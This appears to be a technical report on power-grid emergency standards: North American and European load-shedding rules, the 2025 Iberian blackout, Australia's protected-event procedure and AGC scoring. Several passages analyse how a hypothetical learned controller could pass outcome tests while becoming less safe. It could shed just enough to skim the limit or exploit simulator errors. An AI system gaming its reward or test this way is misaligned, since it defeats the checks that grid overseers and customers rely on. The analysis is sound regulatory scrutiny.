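Generators have their own protective relays, which trip them at very low or very high frequency. The simulation has to include any large unit or plant whose low-frequency trip setting is above a curve 0.2 Hz below the lower limit. For example, it must include a generator that trips immediately at 57.9 Hz, even though frequency should never fall that far.

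### An island 2,500 MW short

Suppose an island at 60 Hz has 10,000 MW of load and 7,500 MW of generation, an imbalance of 25%. Its machines store 37.5 gigawatt-seconds of energy, equal to five seconds of their output. The island's frequency starts to fall at 2,500 × 60 / (2 × 37,500), or 2 Hz per second.

The island uses the Western Power Pool's steps, so each block is 560 MW. Each block disconnects 14 cycles (0.233 seconds) after frequency reaches that block's trigger. This is the longest delay the western plans allow. For simplicity, this example ignores governors and the fall in motor demand.

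| Block | Trigger | Time of disconnection | Frequency at that moment | Shortfall afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.3 Hz | 0.58 s | 58.83 Hz | 1,940 MW |
| 2 | 59.2 Hz | 0.63 s | 58.76 Hz | 1,380 MW |
| 3 | 59.0 Hz | 0.73 s | 58.65 Hz | 820 MW |
| 4 | 58.8 Hz | 0.84 s | 58.58 Hz | 260 MW |
| 5 | 58.6 Hz | 1.04 s | 58.54 Hz | 300 MW surplus |

Frequency falls to a low of 58.54 Hz, well above the 58.0 Hz limit, then rises by 0.24 Hz per second and passes 59.3 Hz about four seconds after the island formed. The relays have shed 300 MW too much load, so governors have to reduce generation by that amount before frequency goes too high.

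The load-shedding steps overlap because frequency falls past three of the five triggers before the first block disconnects. If the machines stored half as much energy, frequency would fall past all five and reach a low of 58.09 Hz.

The design is also sensitive to customer demand. If demand on the chosen feeders is a seventh lower than planned, each block sheds only 480 MW and the island stays 100 MW short. Frequency then drifts down and crosses the rising lower limit after a little over four seconds, unless governors or slowing motors make up the shortfall.

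A generator set to trip at too high a frequency does more damage. If a 500 MW plant trips at 58.7 Hz, the total shortfall becomes 3,000 MW. The five blocks shed 2,800 MW, which leaves the island 200 MW short with no blocks left to shed. A planner who finds this in simulation can ask the plant's owner for a lower trip setting or add load to the programme.

### When a programme fails its simulation

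Planners must repeat the simulation at least every five years and review the programme within a year of any real islanding event in which frequency falls below the first trigger. If the review finds deficiencies, they have two years from the event to reassess the design. A design that fails the assessment needs a corrective action plan with a schedule.

In western North America, simulated frequency fell below 58 Hz in each of the last three regional assessments (2019, 2021 and 2023). In the 2023 assessment, some generators also exceeded the voltage limits in every simulation.

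WECC's working group suspected the grid model as well as the load-shedding programme. It found wrong substation loads, outdated generator models and incorrect relay times. In the model of the northern island, relays covered only 25.6% of the load, less than either western plan requires. Part of the gap may exist because a load sometimes gets a new identifier in a new version of the grid model, and the software then loses its link to the relay. But northern utilities check their coverage at the winter peak and the simulation used a summer day, so there may also be a real shortage in summer.

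The working group decided to correct the model first. If that was not enough, planners would add relays in the model and install them on the grid only if the simulation then passed. Increasing the percentages in the plans was the last resort. This order makes sense because installing relays is expensive and slow. A proposal to delay the loss of some generators in the simulation, so that the island no longer loses 25% of its supply at once, is harder to defend because it makes the test easier without making the model more accurate. WECC did want the delay kept as short as possible, with frequency still falling to the lowest triggers.

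The plan set a deadline of 27 September 2026 for the last new relays. By then, the region would have gone seven and a half years without a valid report.

The western version of the standard did not require a corrective action plan because the requirement was "inadvertently left out" when the regional text was written (WECC, 2026). WECC's 2025 draft, *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, adds it. The ballot closed on 6 April 2026 with 100% approval (Crane, 2026, *Notice of WECC-0157 Ballot Results*), and the next step was to present the results to WECC's standards committee.

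### The European schedule

The annex to *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017) prescribes the load-shedding steps in European law. The values below are as they stood at the end of 2020. Percentages refer to a country's total load.

| | Continental Europe | Nordic | Great Britain | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shedding starts at | 49.0 Hz | 48.7–48.8 Hz | 48.8 Hz | 48.85 Hz |
| Load shed at the start | 5% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
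| Final mandatory level | 48.0 Hz | 48.0 Hz | 48.0 Hz | 48.5 Hz |
| Total load shed by then | 45% | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| Minimum number of steps | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Largest step | 10% | 15% | 10% | 12% |
| Permitted deviation | ±7 points | ±10 points | ±10 points | ±7 points |

The target share of load to shed rises in a straight line as frequency falls from the start of shedding to the end. In continental Europe it rises from 5% at 49 Hz to 45% at 48 Hz. At 48.5 Hz a country should therefore have shed 25% of its load, though anything from 18% to 32% is acceptable. Six steps 0.2 Hz apart would fit the line exactly if the first shed 5% and the others 8% each.

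The European Commission tells grid companies not to add intentional delay to the time relays and circuit breakers need to operate, but the annex gives no operating time for relays. Companies must also avoid disconnecting generators where they can, especially those that provide inertia, and limit the risk that shedding pushes voltages or power flows outside their limits. Before shedding starts, storage that is charging must switch to generating or disconnect.

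If the island in the example were in continental Europe, its frequency would start at 50 Hz and fall by 1.67 Hz per second. Given the same relay delay, four of the six steps above would operate and shed 2,900 MW, and frequency would stop falling at about 48.3 Hz. The remaining two steps could shed another 1,600 MW. The western plans have no such reserve, because NERC's test only covers imbalances of up to 25%.

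### An outcome or a schedule

NERC sets the required result and lets planners choose the load-shedding steps, while the EU sets the steps itself. One likely reason is that continental Europe is a single synchronous grid run by many national companies. If one country shed much less load than the others, it would draw power from its neighbours during the emergency and could overload the lines between them. A common schedule makes every country contribute at about the same frequency. North American planners face the same problem, which is why western utilities follow shared plans, but NERC leaves planners to arrange such plans themselves.

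A regulator can easily audit the schedule without a grid model by adding up the load behind each relay and comparing the total with the annex. But compliance does not show that a particular island would survive, and a country can meet every number in the annex while its voltages go out of control. NERC's approach tests survival directly, though the western assessments show how much the result depends on the model.

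A learned controller could satisfy a rule about outcomes with any pattern of shedding that keeps frequency between the curves, but it could not replace the European relays, because EU law requires set amounts of load to disconnect at set frequencies. The regulation allows some earlier shedding based on how fast frequency is falling, but only when the fall is faster than the grid's reference incident would cause, and the grid operator must justify the arrangement to its national regulator.

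### The Iberian blackout

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the load-shedding schemes in Spain and Portugal met the applicable requirements but could not stop the blackout of 28 April 2025, a collapse driven by high voltage. The article summarises the expert panel's final report of March 2026.

Many Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor. They absorbed reactive power, which lowers the voltage, in proportion to the real power they produced. When their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. Other plants then tripped to protect their equipment, which removed more absorption and raised the voltage again. Spain lost more than 2.5 GW of generation in about 78 seconds. Half an hour earlier, operators had cut exports and reconnected lines to damp two episodes of oscillation. This worked, but it also raised the voltage and made the grid more vulnerable.

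ENTSO-E dates the fall in frequency to 12:33:19, after the three largest losses of generation, so load shedding cannot have started the cascade. It also had almost no time to help, because the alternating-current lines to France tripped two seconds later. Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout* reports an earlier ENTSO-E timeline in which frequency fell to 48 Hz, the lowest frequency in the European schedule, before those lines disconnected. In the panel's simulations, more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe.

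It is less certain whether shedding made the voltage worse. The Spanish government's report of June 2025 found that it may have done so by unloading the lines, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*. The diagram of causes in ENTSO-E's briefing on the final report includes a further loss of reactive power absorption by load and generators. Disconnecting customers would have that effect, but the diagram does not name load shedding as the reason. Shedding probably raised the voltage somewhat in the last seconds, when the grid could no longer be saved.

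In June 2025 the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), reported that load shedding had worked correctly on the transmission grid, but that it did not yet have the information to assess shedding in the distribution networks. The panel has since recommended that operators be able to see power flows in real time down to individual feeders.

A simulation under PRC-006-5 might not have revealed the danger of the Iberian cascade. According to a passage of the final report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), Spanish voltage was above 1.1 times normal for 16 seconds, and NERC's limit allows 45 seconds at that level. The standard also requires the model to include generators that trip on frequency but does not list those that trip on voltage, so a planner could comply with a model in which the cascade cannot happen.

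The panel recommended switching shunt reactors automatically and adopting defence plans that respond to fast voltage changes. It also recommended that load shedding avoid disconnecting feeders that are exporting solar power.

### Would simulation be enough for learned load shedding?

A learned controller could pass every simulation in PRC-006-5 and still be less safe than the relays it replaced, partly because training tends to remove any safety margin the test does not require. The relays in the example kept frequency half a hertz above the limit, though nobody designed them to. A controller rewarded for shedding less load, and penalised only for crossing the curve, would learn to let frequency fall almost to 58.0 Hz. If it stopped the fall at 58.02 Hz, with frequency dropping at 2 Hz per second, the margin would disappear if the breakers opened 10 milliseconds later than the model assumes.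 WECC found several loads that took longer to trip than the western plans allow.

Training can also produce a controller that exploits errors in the simulator. Suppose twenty substations each supply 100 MW, but the model lists ten at 120 MW and ten at 80 MW. An engineer who ignores those figures when choosing substations will pick about as many of each, and the errors will roughly cancel. A controller trained to disconnect as few substations as possible will choose the ones listed at 120 MW. If it disconnects eight, the model predicts a reduction of 960 MW, but the actual reduction is 800 MW. Running more scenarios on the same model would not reveal the error, and most published experiments on learned load shedding used one grid model for both training and testing.

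Frequency relays are also easier to test with a few scenarios. A relay set to 59.3 Hz trips at that frequency whatever caused the drop. A controller that also measures voltages and power flows might shed different loads in two islands with the same frequency, so a test of one 25% shortfall is little guide to how it will respond to another.

Planners should therefore test a learned scheme in simulation against fixed curves, and also on a second grid model that its developers have never used, built from separately collected data. They should vary the stored energy, customer demand and breaker times within realistic error ranges, and require the scheme to pass every time with some margin. Recordings of real disturbances would help check both models, but severe disturbances are rare.

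The existing relays should stay in place as a backup. The controller could shed load early, from feeders outside the relays' blocks, and the relays would still operate if it shed too little. They would not stop the controller from shedding load needlessly, so a separate cap on its shedding is required. The review after an islanding event would not catch needless shedding either, because it applies only if frequency falls below the first trigger. If the controller ran from a control centre, it would also need approval under PRC-012-2 as a remedial action scheme.

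A planner could get part of the benefit of machine learning with much less risk by using it only to choose the settings. These would be five trigger frequencies and five block sizes, installed in ordinary relays. Simulator errors could still lead to poor settings, but an engineer could read all ten numbers and know what each relay would do at any frequency.

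## Choosing which rare events to protect against: the Australian procedure

North American planners design load shedding for a shortfall of up to 25%, whatever the cause. Australia also has a procedure for deciding whether to add protection against a particular rare event. An event with a 2% chance of happening each year can black out a state, but preparing for every rare event all the time would cost too much, because it means buying extra reserves or running lines below their limits.

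### Credible, non-credible and protected events

The market operator, AEMO, classifies a contingency as credible if it considers the event reasonably possible in present conditions, and as non-credible otherwise. Losing one generator is an example of a credible contingency, while losing several at once is an example of a non-credible one. The AEMC Reliability Panel's *Reliability and Security Frameworks in the NEM* (2026) explains that AEMO can reclassify a non-credible event as credible in abnormal conditions such as a bushfire. A protected event remains non-credible, but the Reliability Panel has decided that it is worth preparing for.

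| | Credible | Protected | Other non-credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | AEMO | Reliability Panel, at AEMO's request | AEMO |
| Preparation | Reserves and limits on power flows | The same, and emergency schemes if needed | Emergency schemes only |
| Automatic load shedding | Not allowed | Some allowed | Allowed |

Individual non-credible events are rare, but as a group they are fairly common. According to AEMO's *2026 General Power System Risk Review Report* (2026), one in Queensland in May 2021 disconnected 3,045 MW of generation, and another in Victoria in February 2024 disconnected about 2,484 MW. In the year to June 2026, three power stations each lost two large units at once.

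### The 2016 blackout and the 2017 rule

On 28 September 2016, storms brought down three major transmission lines in South Australia. The faults came in quick succession, and the controls on nine wind farms responded by cutting output. The state lost 456 MW of generation, and imports from Victoria over the Heywood interconnector surged to replace it. A special protection scheme then tripped the interconnector. South Australia had too little generation to supply itself, and the whole state blacked out. AEMO found that the state would probably have avoided the blackout if the wind farms had stayed on, according to SBS's *SA's blackout*.

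The emergency frequency control schemes rule took effect on 6 April 2017, about six months after the blackout. AEMC's *New rules for emergency frequency control schemes* attributes the proposals to South Australia's energy minister and says the rule is needed because the power system loses inertia as conventional generators retire, which could leave existing load shedding too slow. The blackout probably made the rule more urgent, but it was not the stated reason.

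### From risk review to declaration

AEMC's *National Electricity Amendment (Emergency frequency control schemes) Rule 2017 No. 2* (2017) sets out the procedure. AEMO first reviews non-credible events that could cause cascading outages or major supply disruptions. It ranks them by likelihood, consequences and whether an affordable remedy is likely to exist. The 2017 rule required a review every two years and covered only frequency. AEMO now publishes a broader review by 31 July each year.

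For each priority event, AEMO compares remedies such as a new line, an emergency scheme or protected event status. Only AEMO can ask the Panel to declare a protected event. Its request must estimate how likely the event is, how much demand would go unserved and what each recommended option would cost.

The Panel consults the public and weighs the cost of preparing for the event against the damage avoided. Suppose a storm would black out a region once in 50 years, at a cost of $400 million. Preventing the blackout is worth $8 million a year, so precautions costing $5 million a year are worthwhile. If the storm comes only once in 100 years, the benefit falls to $4 million a year and the same precautions cost more than they save. The decision therefore depends heavily on a probability that is hard to estimate from a few decades of records.

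If the Panel declares the event protected, it must publish its reasons, including the costs and benefits it considered. If the remedy includes a new or modified emergency scheme, the Panel also sets a standard for it. The standard describes the scheme and its target capabilities, which may include when it can respond, how fast it responds and how much load or generation it may shed. The rule defines these capabilities as an "intended (but not guaranteed)" service.

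### Who designs the schemes, sets them and pays

Network companies design, buy, install, test and maintain the schemes. AEMO determines the settings after consulting the companies, which may not use settings that conflict with AEMO's schedule. The schedules are confidential, so the public can read why the Panel wants a scheme but not exactly when the scheme will act. State officials must approve the order in which a scheme sheds sensitive loads.

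A large network investment must normally pass a separate economic test. The rule exempts schemes for protected events because the Panel has already compared their costs and benefits. Customers pay for the equipment through network charges that the Australian Energy Regulator (AER) approves, and for operating limits through higher market costs. For other remedies, it can be less clear who will pay. Transgrid, the New South Wales transmission company, asked AEMO in 2026 for clearer funding and approval arrangements. AEMO agreed that these arrangements mattered but said they were not its responsibility.

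### South Australia's protected event

AEMO's first review, in 2018, found that winds above 140 km/h raised the risk of line faults in South Australia that could cause the loss of the Heywood interconnector. On 20 June 2019 the Panel declared the only protected event so far. It covered the loss of several transmission elements, and the resulting disconnection of generation, during periods when the national weather bureau was forecasting destructive winds.

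During such forecasts, AEMO had to limit imports over Heywood to 250 MW. This left room on the interconnector for the surge that would follow a loss of generation inside the state. The declaration also required an upgrade to a scheme that detects such surges and discharges batteries or sheds load in response. AEMO estimated a net benefit of $1.5 million to $10 million a year, according to AEMC (2019). GHD Advisory, the Panel's outside engineers, supported the 250 MW limit as a starting point in *Protected Event* (2019) but recommended reviewing it as the scheme proved effective.

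The AEMC Reliability Panel's *Revoking the South Australian protected event* (2023) ended the declaration from 30 March 2024. A new interconnector to New South Wales was about to open, and keeping the old terms would probably have restricted imports more than necessary. AEMO also had another way to manage the risk. Since March 2023, the rules had let it reclassify events such as storms, whose exact effects nobody can list beforehand. It could treat the loss of up to 500 MW of South Australian generation as credible whenever the bureau forecast destructive winds.

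Operations changed little at first. AEMO planned to keep the 250 MW limit until the new interconnector connected. The standard for protected events let frequency fall to 47 Hz, but AEMO had already been operating to keep it above 49 Hz, as required for credible events.

The larger change was that AEMO can now decide on its own to reclassify an event, using published criteria, and must report its reasons every six months. The generating company CS Energy preferred this arrangement because the Panel's process is slow. Even the uncontested revocation took five months from AEMO's request to the final decision. But market participants had known in advance from the declaration what limits would apply, so the Panel asked AEMO to publish the new limits.

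### Load shedding and rooftop solar

Emergency schemes have to cover the events that nobody prepares for individually, and rooftop solar is weakening the main scheme, automatic load shedding. A load-shedding relay disconnects a whole feeder, the line that supplies a neighbourhood, along with any solar panels connected to it. If customers use 10 MW and their panels produce 4 MW, tripping the feeder relieves the grid of only 6 MW. If the panels produce 13 MW, the feeder is exporting 3 MW, and tripping it makes the shortage worse.

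This can happen across a whole state. AEMO's *2025 South Australian Electricity Report* (2025) records grid demand of −209 MW on 19 October 2024, a mild, sunny Saturday when some large industrial customers were also offline. Rooftop panels and other small generators were producing more than the state's customers used, so disconnecting every feeder then would have removed about 209 MW of supply from the grid. *Enhanced tools necessary for managing a high distributed solar photovoltaic electricity system* (Panicciari et al.) reports that minimum demand across the eastern grid has been falling by more than 1.2 GW a year on average.

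South Australia uses dynamic arming, which blocks a relay while its feeder is exporting. Suppose a scheme covers 100 feeders, of which 60 each draw 5 MW and 40 each export 3 MW. Without dynamic arming, the scheme trips them all, removing 300 MW of demand but also 120 MW of supply, for a net relief of 180 MW. With dynamic arming, it leaves the exporting feeders connected and gets the full 300 MW. The scheme depends on correct readings of flow direction, since a wrong reading could block a feeder that should trip.

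AEMO reports uneven progress elsewhere. In Victoria, large wind and solar farms connect behind some load-shedding relays. The network company AusNet proposed a remedy and AEMO approved it, but the AER found that the remedy did not comply with an incentive scheme for network performance. AusNet now proposes to remove the exporting feeders from load shedding. This would prevent harmful trips at midday, but the feeders would also be unavailable for load shedding in the evening, when they draw power again. In New South Wales and Queensland, companies still need better meters to find all the feeders that export.

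In 2022 AEMO recommended restoring the emergency response to 60% of customers' underlying demand, or as close as possible, at all times. It has since closed the recommendation, but the repairs continue, and AEMO planned a new review for the second half of 2026 to assess whether load shedding is adequate.

### Too much generation, and risks AEMO accepts

When a region separates from its neighbours while exporting heavily, it has too much generation and its frequency rises. Over-frequency generation shedding schemes respond by tripping generators. They operate in Tasmania, South Australia and western Victoria. AEMO recommended one for Queensland in 2022 and reported in its 2026 review that 10 of 19 generators had the new settings. Until the rest have them, the scheme can trip less generation than its designers intended.

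The interconnector between Queensland and New South Wales may be a candidate for a second protected event. When it carries its maximum flow south, losing less than 1,500 MW of generation in Victoria could make it unstable. AEMO expects that figure to rise to just under 2,000 MW by 2030. In one study with low demand, reducing the flow by about 500 MW let the grid withstand the loss of about 1,000 MW more generation. AEMO forecasts southward flows of 1,350 MW or more for only 1% of 2030, so limiting the flow only at those times might cost little.

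A remedial action scheme would be hard to design for this risk, because many different losses south of Queensland could cause the instability. AEMO has not yet recommended a declaration. It will consider one if the dangerous conditions last "beyond tolerable limits", but it does not specify in its recommendation how long that is.

AEMO has already accepted some risks. Its *2024 GPSRR* (2024) found that a breaker failure at Victoria's Loy Yang substation could disconnect about 1,300 MW and start a severe cascade. AEMO's Victorian planning arm later concluded that rebuilding the substation probably would not be worth the cost because the failure is so unlikely. AEMO then closed the recommendation, and both the remaining risk and the reason for accepting it are public.

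### The 2026 rule change requests

AEMO complained in 2023 that the protected event rules were too slow and prescriptive. The rules require AEMO to manage every aspect of security to the same limits as for a credible event, even if only one aspect is at risk. AEMO promised to review the arrangements and consider asking for a rule change.

The two security requests in AEMC's *Security framework enhancements and Clarity and transparency in security frameworks* (2026) mainly address a different problem. AEMO wants to give network companies five years instead of three to secure enough inertia and system strength, which keeps voltages stable. It also wants power station owners to give five years' notice of closure instead of three and a half. The Australian Energy Council and the Clean Energy Council, two industry associations, want a single body to decide how much of each security service the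 grid should have, taking account of the level of risk to be maintained.

AEMC opened a joint consultation on both requests on 12 March 2026, the first stage of its process, but had not yet decided whether to combine them. Its summary of the requests includes no change to how the Panel declares a protected event. But the associations' proposal would extend a similar principle to inertia and system strength, with one accountable body deciding openly how much risk is acceptable.

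### Tolerated risk for a learned controller

Whoever sets the penalty for a voltage collapse when training a controller also decides what failure rate to tolerate, as the earlier reward example showed. A developer might set that penalty alone, in code. A regulator could instead set the value of lost load and the cost of a blackout after public consultation, as the Panel does, and require the developer to use them. This would not guarantee that the controller behaves well, but the developer would no longer decide the trade-off.

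The Panel's standard for a scheme would also suit a learned controller, because it specifies what the scheme should be able to do rather than how the scheme decides.

The controller's own failures are much harder to fit into this procedure. The South Australian event can be described in one sentence, and a weather forecast gives warning of it. The hypothetical controller might fail because of an unusual pattern in its 72 measurements, even with all equipment working, and nobody would know the pattern beforehand. Even in 2016, the blackout resulted from a series of individually ordinary faults combined with a setting that many wind farms shared. Engineers could find and change that setting afterwards, but a trained network may have no single setting to correct.

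Conventional software can cause similar problems. On 19 August 2025, an error at one forecasting provider changed the output forecasts for 34 wind and solar farms. Generation exceeded what the grid needed by up to about 1,700 MW, and frequency stayed above its normal range for about 15 minutes. AEMO plans to consider this risk in its 2027 review.

A regulator can define the event by its effect, for example "the controller sheds 400 MW when nothing is wrong", instead of listing its causes. AEMO's interconnector studies used much the same method, increasing the size of the loss until the grid became unstable. The method shows how much harm a false operation would do, but a cost-benefit comparison also requires its probability.

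Simulation is unlikely to supply that probability. The hypothetical controller makes ten decisions a second, or about 315 million a year. To average one false operation in 50 years, it could make only one in about 16 billion decisions. Successive decisions are nearly identical, so the controller faces far fewer distinct situations than that, but nobody knows how many. Testing it on 50,000 simulated faults would reveal little about its rate of false operation, because the grid will have no fault during almost all the time the controller is running.

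The regulator could therefore begin by treating a false operation as credible. The rest of the grid would then have to withstand the sudden loss of 400 MW of demand, or 250 MW with the cap, without further shedding. A failure to act is harder to treat this way. If the regulator assumed that the controller might fail whenever two lines tripped, the utility would have to reduce imports until the city could survive without the controller, and would then have little reason to install one. The controller is therefore useful only if someone decides how often it may fail to act.

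## Judging automatic generation control by its results

Automatic generation control (AGC) needs no approval as a remedial action scheme. North American standards instead regulate it by its results, evaluating each balancing authority on its imbalance and letting the authority choose its own control program. European law also evaluates results, but it prescribes the type of controller too.

### From measurement to generator signal

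AGC software first calculates the area control error (ACE), the area's imbalance in megawatts. NERC gives the formula as:

ACE = (NI_A − NI_S) − 10 · B · (F_A − F_S) − I_ME

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| NI_A | Net power actually leaving the area, in MW (negative for imports) |
| NI_S | Net power scheduled to leave the area, in MW |
| B | Frequency bias: the area's duty to support frequency, in MW per 0.1 Hz, always negative |
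| 10 | Converts the bias to MW per Hz |
| F_A, F_S | Actual and scheduled frequency, in Hz |
| I_ME | Correction for known meter errors, normally close to zero |

Western authorities add a further term that corrects the drift of clocks driven by the grid's frequency.

Suppose an area has a bias of −200 MW per 0.1 Hz and has agreed to export 500 MW. It exports only 390 MW, and the frequency is 59.98 Hz. With no meter error, its ACE is (390 − 500) + 2,000 × (−0.02), or −150 MW. The area should be generating 150 MW more, of which 110 MW would restore its exports and 40 MW would help raise the frequency.

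The bias term also stops AGC from reversing the governors' response. If a power station fails in another area and the frequency falls by 0.02 Hz, governors in this area might raise output by 40 MW. Exports would then be 40 MW above schedule, and without the bias term AGC would cut generation to remove the apparent surplus. With the bias term, ACE is 40 − 40 = 0, so AGC does not cut the extra output.

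ACE fluctuates constantly as customers switch equipment on and off, and generators would wear out if they followed every change. AGC software therefore smooths ACE. A simple filter might add 20% of each new reading to 80% of the previous smoothed value. If ACE drops suddenly from zero to −150 MW, the smoothed value is −30 MW after one cycle and about −101 MW after five, or 20 seconds with a four-second cycle. Heavier smoothing reduces wear on the generators but delays the correction.

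The software then divides the correction among generators, for example in shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. A 100 MW correction would require 50 MW from the first generator. If that generator can change its output by only 10 MW a minute, the full correction takes five minutes. The software sends each generator either a pulse to raise or lower its output or a target output level, and starts again with new measurements a few seconds later. A learned controller could replace the filter, the sharing rule or both.

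### Control Performance Standard 1

NERC's *Real Power Balancing Control Performance* (BAL-001-2) has two requirements, and neither mentions the control algorithm. The first is Control Performance Standard 1 (CPS1), which measures whether an area's errors make the frequency better or worse. For each minute, the authority averages its ACE and the frequency error and calculates:

minute factor = ACE / (−10 · B) × (F_A − F_S)

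It then averages these factors over the previous twelve months:

CPS1 = (2 − average factor / ε1²) × 100%

The constant ε1 is a target for the typical size of one-minute frequency errors. It is 0.018 Hz in the Eastern Interconnection, 0.0228 Hz in the Western, 0.030 Hz in Texas and 0.021 Hz in Québec. The authority must score at least 100%, and it recalculates the score every month.

For the example area, assumed to be in the east, −150 MW divided by 2,000 MW per Hz is −0.075 Hz. Multiplying by the frequency error of −0.02 Hz gives 0.0015, and dividing by 0.018² gives 4.63. The score for that minute is (2 − 4.63) × 100%, or about −263%. The same ACE would produce a very different score at other frequencies.

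| ACE | Frequency | Score for the minute |
|---|---|---|
| −150 MW | 59.98 Hz | −263% |
| −150 MW | 60.00 Hz | 200% |
| −150 MW | 60.01 Hz | 431% |

At 60.01 Hz the grid has too much generation, so an area that generates too little is helping.

If every area scored exactly 100%, one-minute frequency errors would have a typical size equal to the target, ε1. NERC set the targets at roughly 1.6 times the historical errors, so a typical area scores about 160%, and an authority could replace its controller with a noticeably worse one and still pass. NERC aimed to stop performance from getting much worse, not to improve it. One-minute errors in the east were about 0.010 Hz at the time, and a target at that level would have put half the authorities there in breach on the first day.

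Texas has only one balancing authority, so its score depends on frequency alone. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026) reports a score of 177.2% for 2025, up from 175.5% in 2024. Under the scoring formula, that means typical one-minute frequency errors fell from 14.8 to 14.3 thousandths of a hertz.

### The limit on ACE and the 30-minute rule

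The second requirement sets a Balancing Authority ACE Limit (BAAL), which tightens as frequency moves away from its scheduled value. When frequency is low, only the lower limit applies:

lower limit = −10 · B × (3 · ε1)² / (F_A − F_S)

The upper limit has the same form and applies when frequency is high. At exactly the scheduled frequency there is no limit. The area in the example would have these lower limits:

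| Frequency | Lower ACE limit |
|---|---|
| 59.99 Hz | −583 MW |
| 59.98 Hz | −292 MW |
| 59.96 Hz | −146 MW |
| 59.93 Hz | −83 MW |

An ACE of −150 MW is therefore acceptable at 59.98 Hz but not at 59.96 Hz. An authority breaks the rule if its one-minute average ACE stays outside the limit for more than 30 consecutive minutes. The violation is in the most severe class if ACE stays outside the limit for more than 75 minutes. A minute with ACE exactly at the limit scores −700% on CPS1.

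Anyone checking compliance should calculate the limits from the formula in the standard, because NERC's reference document includes a table of lower limits that do not match it. For a bias of −1,000 MW per 0.1 Hz and a frequency of 59.946 Hz, the table lists −360 MW, but the formula gives −540 MW.

FERC (2015) approved BAL-001-2 in Order No. 810. The wind company NaturEner had asked FERC to let authorities stay outside their limits for 60 minutes instead of 30, so that they could correct an imbalance by trading. FERC kept the 30-minute period, which matches the time operators have to deal with breaches of the most important transmission limits. NERC advises reliability coordinators to contact an authority that has been outside its limit for more than 15 minutes. NERC was still using BAL-001-2 in July 2025.

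### Recovery, governor response and measurements

Three other standards cover what BAL-001-2 leaves out.

| Standard | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| BAL-002-3 | Bring ACE back to zero, or to its earlier value if that was negative, within 15 minutes of a large loss of generation; restore reserves within a further 90 minutes |
| BAL-003-2 | Provide a set share of the grid's automatic response to frequency changes, judged by the median over a year's events; use an approved frequency bias |
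| BAL-005-1 | Collect the data for ACE at least every six seconds, with frequency meters accurate to 0.001 Hz |

Under BAL-002-3, an authority that cannot recover in time because of certain emergencies must tell its reliability coordinator and provide a recovery plan with a target time. FERC's *Delegated Letter Order* explains that NERC added this duty at the commission's direction. Texas RE's *Resource Adequacy Detailed Analysis* reports that ACE in Texas took an average of 5.0 minutes to recover from generation losses in 2025, which leaves plenty of margin.

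BAL-003 mainly tests governors and batteries, not AGC, but it also regulates the frequency bias used in the ACE formula. According to Coyne's *Standards Subject to Future Enforcement*, NERC is considering further changes and surveyed the industry about them in October 2025.

The scores are unreliable if the measurements are wrong, so NERC's *Balancing Authority Control* (BAL-005-1) sets standards for the data. The system that calculates ACE must be available for at least 99.5% of each year, and a balancing authority that cannot calculate ACE for more than 30 minutes must notify its reliability coordinator. These requirements would be the same if a neural network used the data.

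### The European controller and its targets

European grid operators calculate a similar error, the frequency restoration control error, for each control area. In continental Europe, this error is the area's ACE. A controller uses it to activate automatic frequency restoration reserve (aFRR) from power plants and batteries.

In continental Europe and the Nordic countries, the European Commission requires this controller to have proportional-integral behaviour. Its output, the reserve to activate, is the sum of two parts:

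output = −(K · e + (1/T) · ∫ e dt)

Here e is the error, K is a gain and T is a time constant. The first part responds to the present error and the second to the error that has built up over time. With K = 0.3 and T = 100 seconds, a steady error of −150 MW activates 45 MW at once and another 1.5 MW every second, for a total of 135 MW after a minute. If all the reserve is in use, the second part could keep growing and later cause an overshoot, so the regulation requires the algorithm to prevent this.

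A neural network with a different kind of response could not lawfully replace this controller, however well it performed. But a trained model could help choose K and T, which an engineer could still read.

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485, Article 128* (2017) sets targets for the error of each control block, which is made up of one or more areas. Each block has a narrow error range (Level 1) and a wider one (Level 2). Over a year, its error, averaged over each 15-minute interval, should be outside the Level 1 range in fewer than 30% of intervals and outside the Level 2 range in fewer than 5%. Larger blocks get wider ranges, in proportion to the square root of their obligation to provide frequency containment reserve.

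The grid operators choose the ranges themselves and set them out in ENTSO-E's *All CE TSOs’ agreement on frequency restoration control error target parameters* (2018). The *SAFA Policy on Load Frequency Control and Reserves* lists the values among those that all operators approve, apart from the items that need a regulator's approval. The law fixes the percentages but only requires an operator to "endeavour" to meet them. If a block misses its targets, its operators must analyse the causes and develop remedies.

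Unlike CPS1, these targets do not account for whether an error helps or harms the frequency. They also do not account for how far it goes outside the Level 2 range, so an area could have enormous errors in up to 5% of intervals and still meet the targets. The European Commission partly makes up for this by having operators separately count errors that exceed 60% of the block's restoration reserve and do not fall to 15% of it within 15 minutes.

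### What a score can show about a learned controller

CPS1 works the same way for any controller and needs no grid simulator. A year contains 525,600 minutes, so ordinary weaknesses soon affect the score. The authority must keep the underlying data at its original scan rate for the current year and the three before it, so an investigator can examine much more than the average.

CPS1 measures the performance of the whole balancing authority, though, not just the controller. The score also depends on how operators adjust generation by hand and buy or sell power, and on frequency errors that other areas cause. A good operator could therefore hide the faults of a poor controller. Texas's slightly better score in 2025 does not show that its AGC improved, especially as new batteries were also steadying the frequency.

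An authority could get a fairer comparison by running the old and new controllers on alternate days for several months. It could first run the new one without sending its signals to generators. That would reveal obviously bad commands but would not produce a true score, because the recorded ACE would still result from the old controller's actions.

### Rare failures in a yearly average

Suppose the example area normally scores 160%, but its learned controller responds wrongly to an unusual pattern and leaves the area 1,000 MW short for 20 minutes. At the Eastern Interconnection's average response of about 2,100 MW per 0.1 Hz, frequency falls by about 0.048 Hz. Each minute scores about −7,200%, but together the 20 minutes lower the annual score by only about 0.3 percentage points. The area is far outside its ACE limit, yet it breaks neither rule in BAL-001-2 because the failure ends within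 30 minutes. BAL-002-3 would not apply, since no equipment has failed.

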